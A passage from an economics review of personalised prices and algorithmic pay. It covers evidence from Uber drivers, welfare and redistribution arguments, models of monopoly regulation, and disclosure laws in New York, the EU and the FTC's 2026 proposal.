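The largest British study supports the claim that pay fell and became more variable, but it does not test whether pay is personalised. Binns and colleagues analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers, who used their legal right to request their data. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023. Over the following year, average pay per hour, including time spent waiting for work, fell from £22.20 to £19.06 after inflation. Of the 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after, 93 earned less per hour.

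Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, as the company had said. But its median share rose to 29%, because Uber took more from expensive trips and less from cheap ones, some of which it ran at a loss. Binns and colleagues do not claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, since passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed.

One of their tests suggests that pay was personalized only slightly, if at all. Models using more than 60 features of a trip, such as its length and time, explained 86% of the variation in pay in 2023 and 89% in 2024, about as much as in 2022. This does not rule out personalized pay, because trip length accounts for so much of the variation that a 5% pay cut for some drivers would barely change these percentages.

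Kala's preliminary draft comes closer to a direct test. It covers 1.9 million trips by 647 American drivers between 2021 and 2025. During 2022, Uber introduced upfront offers in 31 of the states covered, while another 15 kept the old rates, so Kala could compare the two groups. Kala uses the share of offers a driver rejects as a measure of how choosy the driver is, and so of the driver's lowest acceptable pay.

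Kala estimates that upfront offers cut the average driver's base pay by about $1 per trip, or 6%. Drivers who rejected fewer offers lost more, by about 11 cents per trip for every ten percentage points lower their rejection rate was. This is what one would expect if the app had learned which drivers would accept less. Pay differences between drivers also widened in the states that switched to upfront offers, but not in the others.

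The statistical evidence is weak, however. The simplest estimate of the average effect is a fall of $0.76, with a standard error of $0.63, so it could easily be chance. The link with rejection rates is significant only at the loosest conventional level. The rejection rates also come from each driver's most recent three months, so for many drivers they may reflect the new system instead of predating it. When Kala estimates what the rates would have been without the change, the link becomes larger but too imprecise to be significant.

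The pattern could also arise because some drivers are choosier than others. Under the old rates, drivers could not see the fare or destination before accepting a trip. Upfront offers show both, so choosy drivers can now pick the trips that pay best. Suppose the app randomly offers $10 or $14 for identical trips, with equal odds. A driver who accepts everything averages $12, while one who rejects the low offers averages $14, even though the app treats them alike. Kala's data contain only completed trips, so they cannot separate this selection from personalized offers. A better test would include rejected offers, or compare what different drivers were offered for the same trip.

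Other results in the draft don't fit the simple explanation that Uber took drivers' rents. Passenger fares fell by $2.60 to $2.90 per trip, more than drivers' base pay did, and drivers waited about 1.6 minutes less between trips. But in Britain, Binns and colleagues found that passengers paid more and drivers waited longer. The British drivers whose hourly pay held up tended to accept more offers. Choosy drivers may earn more per trip but lose that advantage by waiting longer, though the differences in the British data are small.

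### Uber's share of the fare

Campaigners often point to Uber's *take rate*, the share of the fare that does not go to the driver. Estimates vary widely:

- NELP's *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (2025), from an American workers' rights group, cites a study that put it at 42%, up from 32% before upfront pricing.
- Len Sherman of Columbia Business School found that it had passed 50%, according to *Uber's Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026), but his data came from only three drivers, in Dallas, Miami and Tampa.
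- Uber disputes Sherman's estimate and reports an average of 21%, according to Feedbagel's *Uber's take rate exceeds 50% in some cities, driver study finds*.

Part of the gap may come from how each side defines the take rate. In Kala's sample, Uber's service fee averages 23% of the fare and drivers get 64%, so the take rate is 23% if it includes only the service fee and 36% if it includes everything the driver doesn't receive.

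A rising take rate is weak evidence of personalized pay, because Uber could also raise its share by paying every driver less under the same formula. Similarly, most of the drivers' losses in the Liftago simulation came from the platform setting all the prices, not from personal data.

### Rewards for long hours

The clearest evidence that an app uses drivers' own records is about how it assigns trips, not how much each trip pays. *Driving the Drivers* (Chen, Luo and Yuan, 2023) studies a large ride-hailing company in Asia that scores each driver mainly on hours worked over the past thirty days, with extra points for working at certain times of day. Drivers with higher scores get priority when the app assigns trips. Every driver has the same fare schedule, but the favoured drivers earn 8% more per hour because they get more requests and wait less.

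This system bases pay on a worker's own data, but it works more like a screening menu, with better earnings for drivers who commit to long hours and worse earnings for those who want flexibility. Drivers can see their score and the formula behind it, and choose their hours accordingly. It is not an attempt to find the lowest wage each driver would accept.

Chen and colleagues estimate that scrapping the priority system would lower total surplus by 7% at first, because too few drivers would work at unpopular times. After the company adjusted its fares, the loss would be only 1.4%. Drivers who switched to more flexible hours would gain about 3.5%. The company's data therefore improve efficiency, but mostly by shifting when people work. Higher fares could achieve nearly the same result.

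Pay itself can also be personalised. *Preference-aware compensation policies for crowdsourced on-demand services* (2025) presents an algorithm that estimates which offers gig workers will accept and is designed to avoid "overcompensation". The algorithm did up to 10% better than simple pay rules when workers came from different groups, and up to 20% better when they preferred certain locations. As with prices, the results depended on how accurately workers' preferences were estimated. The paper does not show that any platform uses such an algorithm.

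Less is known about ordinary jobs. Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* describes a review of 500 companies that sell AI products to employers, and notes that sellers rarely advertise that they can lower labour costs by changing wages. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages*, says that monitoring data usually affect pay through settings in scheduling and payroll software, such as automatic deductions, rather than through a separate pay-setting tool. These deductions can reduce a worker's pay without any estimate of what the worker would accept.

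### Laws on pay set from personal data

Three American states considered bans in 2026, but none had enacted one by the summer. Colorado came closest when its legislature passed House Bill 26-1210, which covered both prices and wages. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026), the bill as introduced would have banned individualised wages based on "surveillance data", meaning data about a person's characteristics, behaviour or biometrics obtained by observation or inference. The attorney general, district attorneys and affected workers could have sued.

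Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill on 2 June. He objected that it would cover any technology that "incidentally influences a price or wage amount", according to Kiowa County Press's *Colorado governor discusses vetoing 12 of his party's bills*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had warned in *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis* (2026) that the bill could cover common pay tools. EPIC, a privacy group that testified for the bill, responds in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) that the bill had carefully drafted exemptions, but its response concerns consumer discounts, not pay. Polis had signed a broader Colorado law on automated decisions, including employment decisions, on 14 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado Governor signed Act concerning the use of automated decision-making technology* (2026).

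New York's Senate Bill 9132 would ban algorithms that use personal or behavioural data to set wages. LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S09132* (2026) records no progress after the bill was introduced in February. The text published by the New York State Senate exempts algorithms that use only job requirements, performance, qualifications, labour market conditions and the local cost of living. Customer reviews do not count as performance, so a ride-hailing company could not base pay on passengers' ratings. It is less clear whether a driver's record of accepting trips would count. The company could argue that accepting trips is part of doing the job well, but this record is also the most direct evidence of how little pay a driver would accept.

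The Illinois House sent a similar bill back to its Rules Committee on 27 March, according to the General Assembly's *Surveillance-Based Wages* (2026). The official summary refers to the wage paid to an "employee". Unless the bill defines that word broadly, it might not cover drivers whom the apps treat as independent contractors, the group for whom there is most evidence.

Employment status matters in Europe too. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law, and The Portugal Post reports that in Portugal this will require platforms such as Uber Eats to reclassify some couriers as employees. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted a convention on platform work, which will bind only the countries that ratify it. In *What will the new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026), Privacy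 International welcomes the convention's rules on automated systems but calls some of the wording vague. Workers' protection will therefore depend partly on how each country writes those rules into its own law.

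## If the outcome is efficient, why regulate who gets the gains?

In the two-type example with equal numbers of high and low buyers, a perfect signal raises total surplus by 0.25 per buyer. Profit rises by 0.75, and buyers lose 0.5. If the firm handed back between 0.5 and 0.75 per buyer, both the firm and its buyers as a group would be better off than without the signal. Economists call the signal's effect a Kaldor-Hicks improvement because the winners could compensate the losers, but nothing makes this firm do so.

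Compensation would also be harder than it looks from the averages. Only high buyers lose, and they lose 1 each. A flat payment to everybody would have to be 1 per head to compensate them fully, which is more than the firm gained. Paying only the high buyers would cost 0.5 per head, but the government couldn't identify them, because only the firm has the signal and everyone would claim to be a high buyer.

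*Generative AI and Information Asymmetry* concludes from the monopolist's large share that regulation is necessary to promote "fair rent distribution". That doesn't follow from the paper's model, which measures welfare by adding the firm's gains and the other party's with equal weight. Payments between them cancel, so an efficient outcome in which the monopolist takes everything scores as well as any other efficient outcome. To justify regulation, one has to argue either that a dollar should count for more when it goes to some people than to others, or that extraction reduces the total gains.

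### Whose dollar counts for more?

Suppose a dollar for the firm's owners counts for a fraction w of a dollar for its buyers. The perfect signal is then worth 0.75w − 0.5, which is positive only if w is above two thirds. Someone who thinks a dollar does twice as much good for the average buyer as for the average shareholder (w = 0.5) should oppose the signal, even though it makes the market efficient.

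The Sling's *The Perils of Personalized Pricing* (2026) takes roughly this position. In its example, a grocer uses data to sell eggs for $2.65 to someone who would pay at most that. The sale adds to output, but the customer is no better off than without the eggs, so only companies and their owners gain. The article gives no figures on who the owners are. Rich households own most shares, so the owners are plausibly richer than the customers when a firm sells to ordinary households. The case is weaker for a firm like ZipRecruiter, whose customers are businesses.

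Personalised prices also move money among buyers, often in favour of those with lower values for the product. At ZipRecruiter and in the Liftago simulation, more than 60% of customers would have paid less than the best uniform price. *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (2024) studies how to divide a market when gains to buyers with lower values count for more. The basic step is to move buyers into a lower-priced group until adding more would lead the firm to raise that group's price.

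For example, suppose a product costs nothing to make, and 30 buyers value it at 1, another 30 at 2 and another 30 at 3. The best uniform price is 2, which earns the firm 120 and leaves buyers a surplus of 30. Now suppose one group contains all the buyers who value it at 1, 20 who value it at 2 and 10 who value it at 3. The firm can charge this group 1 and everyone else 2. It still earns 120, but buyers' surplus rises to 60.

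Someone who values a dollar for the middle buyers more than four dollars for the top buyers would go further and put all the middle buyers in the cheap group. The top buyers would then pay 3, and profit would rise to 150, so in this example a strong preference for buyers with lower values also makes the firm richer. The buyers with the lowest values gain nothing in either case, because a firm never needs to charge a group less than the lowest value in it.

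A low value is also an unreliable sign of poverty. Some people won't pay much for a taxi because they are poor, and others because they own a car. A poor person with a broken boiler in January may accept almost any price. The pattern is worse among workers. Those who would work for the least, sometimes because they have no savings, lose the most from accurate signals.

### Why not leave it to the tax system?

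Economists' standard objection is that governments should redistribute income through taxes and keep other rules efficient. *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the example of a country where the rich pay 30% income tax and a wasteful legal rule shifts another 1% of their income to the poor. The rich then give up 31 cents of each extra dollar they earn, so the rule and the tax together discourage work as much as a 31% tax would. The country could drop the rule, raise the tax to 31% and give the poor the same money without the waste.

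In their example, a rule on accident damages costs the richest people $1,000 and benefits the poorest by $500. It wastes $250 per person because the rich take too much care and the poor too little. Replacing it with an efficient rule and a slightly steeper income tax leaves everyone as well off as before, and the government has $250 per person left over.

In the two-type example, banning the signal would return money to buyers but reduce total surplus by 0.25 per buyer. A tax of two thirds on the firm's extra profit would raise 0.5 per buyer, as much as the buyers lost, without reducing the surplus. The firm would still sell the same menu, because the menu that maximises profit also maximises any fixed share of profit. The government could spend the tax revenue on poor people, whereas a ban would return the money to high buyers, whether or not they are rich.

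This is a strong argument against using pricing rules to help the poor, but it works only if someone actually adjusts the tax. According to The Sling, any attempt to tax the extra profit and pass it back would face well-financed opposition. Kaplow and Shavell answer a similar complaint by saying that courts could hardly redistribute much without legislators noticing. That answer is weaker here, because legislatures themselves write pricing laws, and a majority may support a pricing law but not a tax.

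A city or a sector regulator may also control prices in one market but not income tax. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2018) study this situation in *Redistribution through Markets*. In their simplest example, equal numbers of buyers and sellers value an object at anything from 0 to 1, and money matters more to the sellers because they are poorer. If a dollar is worth three times as much to a seller, the market price is 0.25, three quarters of the objects change hands, and the total gain is about 0.56. At a regulated price of 0.5, only half the objects change hands. If the sellers who trade are chosen at random, the total gain still rises to about 0.63, because those sellers are paid more and need the money more than the buyers do.

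Dworczak and colleagues find that, under certain technical conditions, a regulator who can make flat cash payments should sometimes ration sales to raise sellers' prices, but never ration purchases to lower buyers' prices. This is because people willing to sell cheaply tend to need the money, so a higher price helps them. Buyers tend to need money less, and the poorest people often don't buy at all, so a lower price does little for them. Since workers sell labour, the case for protecting them through the market is stronger than the case for protecting shoppers. However, the model has many traders on each side and no monopolist.

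Even a government that sets income tax perfectly may have reason to intervene in particular markets. Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, show that income tax is enough if three conditions hold:

- People with the same earning ability but different tastes get the same benefit from an extra dollar.
- Society's concern for a person depends on earning ability and not on tastes.
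- Tastes reveal nothing about earning ability.

If any of these fails, what people buy contains useful information that their income does not. For example, a seriously ill person on a low income has less left after paying for health care than a healthy person on the same income, but income tax treats them alike. In the version of the model where everyone needs a minimum of other goods, the best policy subsidises small purchases and taxes large ones. If the government cares only about the poor, it should set the price of additional large purchases at the level a revenue-maximising monopolist would choose.

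The best redistributive policy can involve price discrimination. Doligalski and colleagues also find cases in which the government should charge people with low incomes less for the same good. Unlike a private monopolist, the government gives the proceeds to the poor. These results support subsidies and taxes on particular goods, but give little support to a rule that everyone must pay the same price.

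### Buyers who expect to keep nothing

Extraction can reduce the total gains, though the tax objection assumes it doesn't. Some products are worth more to buyers who invest time or money in using them, such as a household that moves its photos and devices to one company's system or a business that trains its staff on one supplier's software. Buyers have no reason to make these investments if the supplier will take the whole benefit afterwards.

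Nguyen and Tan (2026) model this in *Profiling and Endogenous Valuation*. A buyer can pay to raise the product's value to them before meeting the seller. The seller sees a signal about the cost of this investment, but not whether the buyer invested. In the following example, the product is worth 60 to a buyer who has not invested and 100 to one who has. The cost of investing is equally likely to be anything between 10 and 30, and production is free. Investing adds 40 and costs at most 30, so it is efficient for every buyer to invest. Average total surplus would then be 80.

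| What the seller knows | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value itself | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| The buyer's cost of investing | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Nothing | 60 | 3.6 | 63.6 |
| The signal that is best for buyers | 60 | 6 | 66 |
| The signal that is best for the seller | 70.4 | 0 | 70.4 |

A seller who sees the buyer's value charges exactly that, so buyers gain nothing by investing and none do. Suppose the seller sees only the buyer's cost of investing. If it expects the buyer to invest, it charges 100, and the buyer regrets investing. If it expects the buyer not to invest, it charges 60, and the buyer wishes they had. Both sides end up randomising, some sales don't happen, and the seller earns no more than it would by charging everyone 60.

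Without any signal, the seller charges 60 just over half the time, which is often enough to make investing worthwhile for the 60% of buyers with the lowest costs. A ban on profiling therefore makes buyers better off than perfect profiling does, without reducing the seller's profit.

However, the example does not support every restriction meant to protect buyers, because both sides do better with some information than with none. Under the best signal for buyers, those with costs below about 14 always get the low price, and the rest get it just often enough to cover their cost of investing. According to Nguyen and Tan, information about people who are unlikely to invest helps both sides by preventing failed sales, while information about people who are likely to invest mainly affects how the gains are divided.

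Total surplus is highest when buyers get nothing. As investment rises, the seller is more tempted to charge everyone 100, so it must earn more from using its signal to be willing not to. Nguyen and Tan prove that this required profit always grows faster than the surplus created by the extra investment. Buyers can therefore get more only if investment falls. In the example, switching from the seller's best signal to the buyers' best signal lowers the seller's profit by 10.4 and raises buyers' surplus by only 6.

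The seller also has to commit to its signal before buyers decide whether to invest. Once they have decided, the seller can always profit by looking at more data. A firm that can't credibly promise not to do this could benefit from a law that forbids it.

The same reasoning applies to a worker deciding whether to learn skills that only one employer needs. If the employer can work out the lowest wage the worker would accept after the training, the worker will not pay for the training. The problem matters most where customers have to commit before they know what they will pay, and it does not arise for a purchase like a box of crackers. Nguyen and Tan do not measure how much investment is lost in practice.

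### Spending too much on data

Extraction can also waste resources because data cost money. The perfect signal is worth 0.75 per buyer to the firm but only 0.25 to society, since the firm takes the other 0.5 from buyers. If the signal costs between 0.25 and 0.75 per buyer, the firm will buy it even though society loses. At a cost of 0.5, for example, the firm gains 0.25 per buyer and society loses 0.25.

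Asriyan and Kohlhas (2026), in *The Macroeconomics of Data*, try to measure how better data affects the whole US economy. They start with managers' published forecasts of their companies' revenue for the coming year. Between 2002 and 2022, these forecasts became 24 to 41% more accurate, depending on the measure. Larger firms forecast better, and the growth in firm size can account for about 80% of the improvement.

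Asriyan and Kohlhas then build a model in which a firm can hire extra labour to process data. From the data, the firm learns how productive it will be, which version of its product most people prefer and how much individual customers like the product. The first two kinds of information help it make the right amount of the right version. To see what the third does, they compare two economies. In one, every firm charges a single price, so it has no use for information about individuals. In the other, firms sort customers by signal and offer each group the most profitable menu, much like the seller in the two-type example.

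They fit both economies to data from 2002 to 2007, then make data processing cheaper and more precise until the simulated forecasts improve by as much as the real ones did.

| Effect of better data, 2002–2022 | Single prices | Price discrimination | Price discrimination with the best tax on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +4.4% | +3.8% | +2.2% |
| Welfare | +1.4% | +0.3% | +0.5% |

The ranges in the paper's abstract, 3.8 to 4.4% for productivity and 0.3 to 1.4% for welfare, are the results from these two economies, not margins of error. Asriyan and Kohlhas expect the real economy to lie between the two.

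Price discrimination doesn't explain the whole gap between productivity and welfare, because the gap is large even with single prices, where the paper proves that firms buy the right amount of data. Productivity means output per worker making goods, excluding workers who process data. Welfare in the model is total consumption, so it falls when people move from making goods to processing data. The drop from 1.4 to 0.3% is a better measure of the harm from price discrimination.

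Overspending on data seems to explain only a small part of that drop. The best tax on data recovers 0.2 of the 1.1 percentage points, although it cuts the share of firms that invest in data from nearly 80% to about 50%. Most of the loss seems to come from the menus, which give too little to people with modest demand when the firm has classed them as keen, and a tax on data does little to change that.

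The model's households own all the firms, so a transfer from customers to shareholders does not count as a loss. The estimated harm is a loss of efficiency, and it gives a reason to regulate even to someone who does not care who gets the gains. It doesn't always call for less data, though. Asriyan and Kohlhas find three cases:

- If more precise information about individuals lowers total surplus, the government should block that information and leave other data alone.
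- If it raises total surplus but raises profit faster, the government should tax data.
- If it raises total surplus faster than profit, firms buy too little data, and the government should subsidise it.

Their estimates for the United States fall into the second case.

The paper's weak point is its evidence on pricing, because it has no data on personal prices. It assumes that data-driven discrimination was negligible in the early 2000s, infers differences in taste from quantity discounts in shops, and sets the growth in firms' knowledge of individuals to match how much faster productivity grew at well-informed firms. Other things could have caused that faster productivity growth. In a version of the model where firms can also build up capital and launch new products, long-run consumption rises by 7.6% with single prices and 4.3% with discrimination. Price discrimination still greatly reduces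 the gain, but the benefits of data no longer look small.

### Is market power the real fault?

With competition, buyers in the running example get the whole 3.25. One can therefore argue that the government should act against the monopoly and not restrict its use of data. The field data also support this argument, since customers lost more from market power than from personalized prices.

Where a government can bring in competitors, doing so is the better remedy, because it helps buyers without giving up efficiency. Better signals also increase what buyers gain from competition. Each buyer gets 0.5 from the monopolist when there is no signal and would gain another 2.75 from competition, and this gain rises to 3.25 with a perfect signal. But some monopolies will last, because a second network would cost too much or because customers want to use the service everyone else uses. Economists have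 a long-standing theory of how to regulate prices in these cases.

### Regulating a firm that knows more than the regulator

A regulator with complete information could set the price at the firm's marginal cost and reimburse any fixed costs. In practice, the firm knows its costs better than the regulator does. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) treats this as a screening problem in which the firm has the private information. The regulator knows the demand curve and offers a menu of prices, each with its own tax or subsidy, and the firm picks one.

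Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and each unit costs the firm either 2 or 4, with equal probability. The regulator would like the price to equal the cost. But a firm with a cost of 2 could claim a cost of 4, sell to 60% of buyers at 4 and earn 1.2 per potential buyer. To get the firm to charge 2, the regulator has to pay it a subsidy of that amount. The regulator can make lying less attractive by setting a higher price for a firm that claims high costs, because such a firm then sells less.

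| | Price if cost is 2 | Price if cost is 4 | Profit of the low-cost firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation, uniform price | 6 | 7 | 1.6 |
| Regulator counts profit at half weight | 2 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Regulator counts only consumers | 2 | 6 | 0.8 |

The regulator screens the firm in the same way that the firm screens its customers. It makes the high-cost firm's price less efficient so that the low-cost firm keeps less rent.

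This approach requires the regulator to know the demand curve and the probability of each possible cost. Guo and Shmaya (2025), in *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, look for policies that work tolerably well without either. Their regulator knows only the highest value any buyer could have. For every possible demand curve and cost, they compare each policy's result with what a fully informed regulator would have achieved, then choose the policy whose worst shortfall is smallest.

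For instance, suppose all buyers have the same value and the regulator knows only that it is at most 100. With a price cap of 30, a firm with a unit cost of 31 would shut down, and buyers could lose gains of 69. With a cap of 70, a firm with no costs could take 70 that buyers might have kept. A cap of 50 limits buyers' loss to 50 in both cases.

Guo and Shmaya show that a regulator who cares only about consumers should cap the firm's average revenue per unit, and that a price cap works equally well. A regulator who cares equally about consumers and profit should instead pay the firm a subsidy on each unit that tops up its price to a target, so that it sells to more people. The regulator should also cap the total subsidy to prevent overproduction. A regulator who cares about profit, but less than about consumers, should combine the cap on average revenue, the subsidy and the cap on the total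 subsidy.

Their firm charges everyone the same price. With personal prices, a cap on average revenue is no longer equivalent to a cap on every price. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and production is free, a firm that charges each buyer their exact value earns 50 per unit on average. It would satisfy an average-revenue cap of 50 while leaving buyers no surplus. A cap of 50 on every price would leave buyers an average surplus of 12.5.

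### When should a regulator allow personal prices?

*Screening Frontiers* (Yang, 2026) studies Baron and Myerson's problem for a monopolist that knows exactly what each customer would pay. The regulator doesn't know how efficient the firm is, but it can set pricing rules and tax or subsidise the firm, with the money going to or coming from consumers. According to Proposition 9, the solution depends on how the cost of serving customers varies with what they would pay.

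Most products cost about the same to supply to every customer. A software licence, for example, costs no more to supply to a keen customer than to a reluctant one. Then uniform prices combined with the right tax or subsidy do as well as any policy could, and the regulator gains nothing from letting the firm use its data. The same is true if keen customers cost more to supply, as long as the cost rises less than proportionally with what they would pay.

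Insurance and credit can be different. People who would pay a lot for health insurance often expect to be ill, and people who would accept a very high interest rate may be close to default. If the cost of serving customers rises more than proportionally with what they would pay, the regulator can generally do better by allowing personal prices and taxing the proceeds.

Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of careful and risky customers. The insurer is equally likely to be efficient or inefficient, and the regulator doesn't know which.

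| | Would pay | Cost to an efficient insurer | Cost to an inefficient insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful customer | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Risky customer | 200 | 150 | 180 |

Covering a careful customer costs an efficient insurer half of what the customer would pay, and covering a risky one costs three quarters. Suppose the regulator cares only about consumers and sets a single price of 100. Everyone buys, and the risky customer gains 100. An inefficient insurer loses 40 on each pair of customers, so it needs a subsidy of 40. An efficient insurer would break even without the subsidy, but the regulator can't tell the two apart, so it has to pay both. After subtracting the subsidy, consumers end up with 60 per pair, which is the most they can get with uniform prices.

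Alternatively, the regulator can allow personal prices and let the insurer choose between covering only careful customers, with a tax of 40 per pair, and covering everyone, with a tax of 90. The inefficient insurer can afford only the lower tax. The efficient one makes 10 either way, so it is willing to cover everyone. Customers pay the full value of their cover but get back an average of 65 per pair from the tax.

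The gain of 5 comes at the expense of risky customers, who go without cover whenever the insurer is inefficient. They also lose the 100 they would have gained from the single price and get a share of the tax revenue instead. A regulator who cares about them in particular might prefer the single price, even though it leaves consumers as a group with less.

If risky customers cost only 80 or 96 to cover, the cost would rise more slowly than what they would pay. The regulator would then want everyone to have cover whichever insurer it faced, and a single price of 100 with a tax would give consumers the best result.

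Yang's condition determines whether uniform prices lose anything, but it doesn't show that personal prices are harmful in themselves. In this model, a regulator can always replace a uniform price with personal prices that keep the same customers served, and return the same total to consumers through taxes. A uniform price has the practical advantage that customers get their share when they buy, without depending on a government to collect it and pay it out. Many consumer protection agencies can restrict prices but can't levy taxes, so they couldn't return any of the gains from personal prices to consumers.

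## What do disclosure duties and control over one's data change?

A consumer agency that cannot tax a firm's profit may still be able to require the firm to tell customers when their data affected a price, or to let them decide which data it gets. Notices mainly help buyers who can buy from another seller. Control over data can help even a monopolist's customers, but only if they can reveal part of what the firm wants to know, or can easily pass for someone else.

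### What a buyer can do with a notice

Suppose a shop works out that a customer would pay 100 for a jacket, and charges her 95. Another shop charges everybody 80, but checking its price would take time and trouble that she values at 5. If she thinks the first shop charges everyone the same, she may not check. A notice that persuades her there is an even chance of saving 15 makes checking worth 7.5 on average, so she checks. Once customers know about the other shop, the first one can charge at most 85, because above that switching saves them more than the 5 they lose in time and trouble.

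The notice also helps the second shop. The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Consumer and Law Student Groups Personalized Algorithmic Pricing Public Comment* (2026) argues that clarity about personalised prices helps businesses that do not use them compete on more equal terms.

All of this depends on the second shop. In the two-type example with a perfect signal, a high buyer pays 9 for something worth 9 to her. Even if the firm tells her how it set the price, her only alternative is to go without. Such a buyer can gain only by hiding her data before the next purchase, or by joining others in complaining enough to embarrass the firm.

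### New York's fixed sentence

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025 (Singer, Chun and colleagues, *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect*, 2025). A business that uses a consumer's personal data to set a price by algorithm must display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" next to the price. The law exempts insurers, many financial firms and discounts for existing subscribers, and it lets taxi apps use a passenger's location to work out the length of a trip without the notice (New York State Senate, *Section 349-A*, 2025). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and she must first send the firm a letter demanding a correction. If the firm ignores the letter, a court can impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

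A law like New York's requires the same sentence whether the data raised the price or lowered it. In the Liftago simulation, most riders gained from personalised prices, and under such a law they would have seen the same words as the riders who lost. The sentence also does not reveal which data mattered, so a shopper who wants a lower price next time does not know what to hide. According to MediaPost's *New York AG Urges Court To Uphold Algorithmic Pricing Law*, the attorney general's office points out that retailers are free to explain more. Firms that use data to give discounts have a good reason to explain this to shoppers. If most of them did, shoppers could start to treat the sentence without an explanation as a sign of a surcharge.

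The law also doesn't cover a practice that its defenders have used as an example. The New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026) states that algorithms charged Mac users more for hotel rooms than PC users, but the BBC headline it cites is about the travel site Orbitz offering Mac users "more costly hotels", not charging them more for the same room. A site that uses personal data only to choose which hotels to show, and charges everyone the same prices, does not have to display the sentence.

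The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued in July 2025, arguing that the law forces shops to speak against their will. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case on 8 October. Under American law, a state that restricts commercial speech must show that the restriction directly advances a substantial interest. The test is easier if the state only makes a business disclose facts about what it sells. Rakoff applied the easier test because the required disclosure is literally true whenever the law requires it, as the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025) show. The retailers had objected that the disclosure makes algorithms sound dangerous, but he called their predictions about consumers' reactions "entirely speculative".

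The National Retail Federation filed its opening brief on appeal, *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026), in January. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports the retailers, lists the appeal as pending on its case page, *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025). In August 2026, the same appeals court struck down a New York City law that made delivery apps give restaurants their customers' names and contact details. According to Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps’ data unconstitutional* (2026), the court objected that the apps had to disclose information about their customers, not just about their own services. The pricing notice concerns how a firm sets its own prices, so this reasoning seems to threaten it less.

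Notices may be easier to defend in court than limits on the pricing itself. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) describes a preliminary ruling of 29 September on New York's law about rent-setting software. The judge treated the software's price recommendations as commercial speech and applied the stricter test. She thought the law would probably fail it, but called the question a "close call".

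The notice may not last. In June, the state legislature passed a ban on surveillance pricing that would delete the required sentence (Clark Hill, *New York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers*, 2026). The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in August (Skadden, *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing*, 2026).

### Saying why, and from what data

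A similar duty took effect earlier in the European Union, in May 2022. Under an amendment to the Consumer Rights Directive, online sellers must tell consumers before they buy if the price was "personalised on the basis of automated decision-making". The duty doesn't cover prices that change only with market demand. As in New York, the seller need not disclose whether the customer is paying more or less than others, or which data it used.

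The US *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing*, published on 19 August 2026, goes further. Under this proposal, a firm should disclose that the price is personalised, the basis for personalising it, and the types of data used. The FTC would apply this wherever consumers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, as they do in a grocery store. Consumers don't expect this for insurance or credit, where the price depends on the customer's own risk.

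The FTC's view is that calling a price "specially selected" would probably mislead customers. It would probably be enough for the firm to say, accurately and completely, that it estimated the customer's willingness to pay from earlier purchases through the same account. A customer who reads that can correct wrong information, shop without logging in or go elsewhere.

The legal argument depends on those options. American law treats a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. The FTC reasons that people cannot avoid a higher price if they don't know it depends on their data. It mentions private browsing, choosing another retailer and not buying as ways to avoid the higher price.

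But most of the FTC's examples involve people who gain little from these options. A food delivery company charges more to people who are less able to leave home, a hotel charges more to someone travelling to a funeral, and a ride-hailing company charges more for a trip to hospital in a life-threatening emergency. The emergency passenger will pay whether or not the app explains the price. The FTC takes no position on whether such prices would still be unfair if the firm fully disclosed them.

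A detailed notice could still protect these people by deterring the firm. New York's sentence lacks that detail, and would read the same on a funeral surcharge as on a birthday discount. But a hotel that had to say it raised the price because its data suggested the guest couldn't miss the trip would risk a scandal, and might decide that the extra revenue wasn't worth it. That would help the captive traveller, even though she could do nothing with the notice.

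The proposal would not bind the FTC or the courts, and the agency would still have to prove in each case that a firm had broken an existing law. The FTC extended the deadline for public comments to 25 September 2026. It is also pressing Delta, Uber, Target and about six other companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay, according to Law360's *FTC Probes Delta, Uber, Others Over Data-Driven Pricing*. In this inquiry, unlike in its earlier study of pricing tools, the FTC is questioning the firms that sell to consumers and pay workers.

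### How many customers would have to object?

If a firm takes the whole surplus, even a mild dislike of personalised pricing can drive buyers away, because a buyer who pays exactly what the product is worth to her loses nothing by refusing. Suppose that a notice makes every buyer in the two-type example insist on a gain of at least c before accepting a personalised price. The perfect signal adds 0.75 per buyer to profit, so if c is more than 0.75, the firm does better by returning to the ordinary menu, with the same result as a ban. If c is smaller, the firm keeps using the signal and cuts its prices by c, which only compensates buyers for the annoyance.

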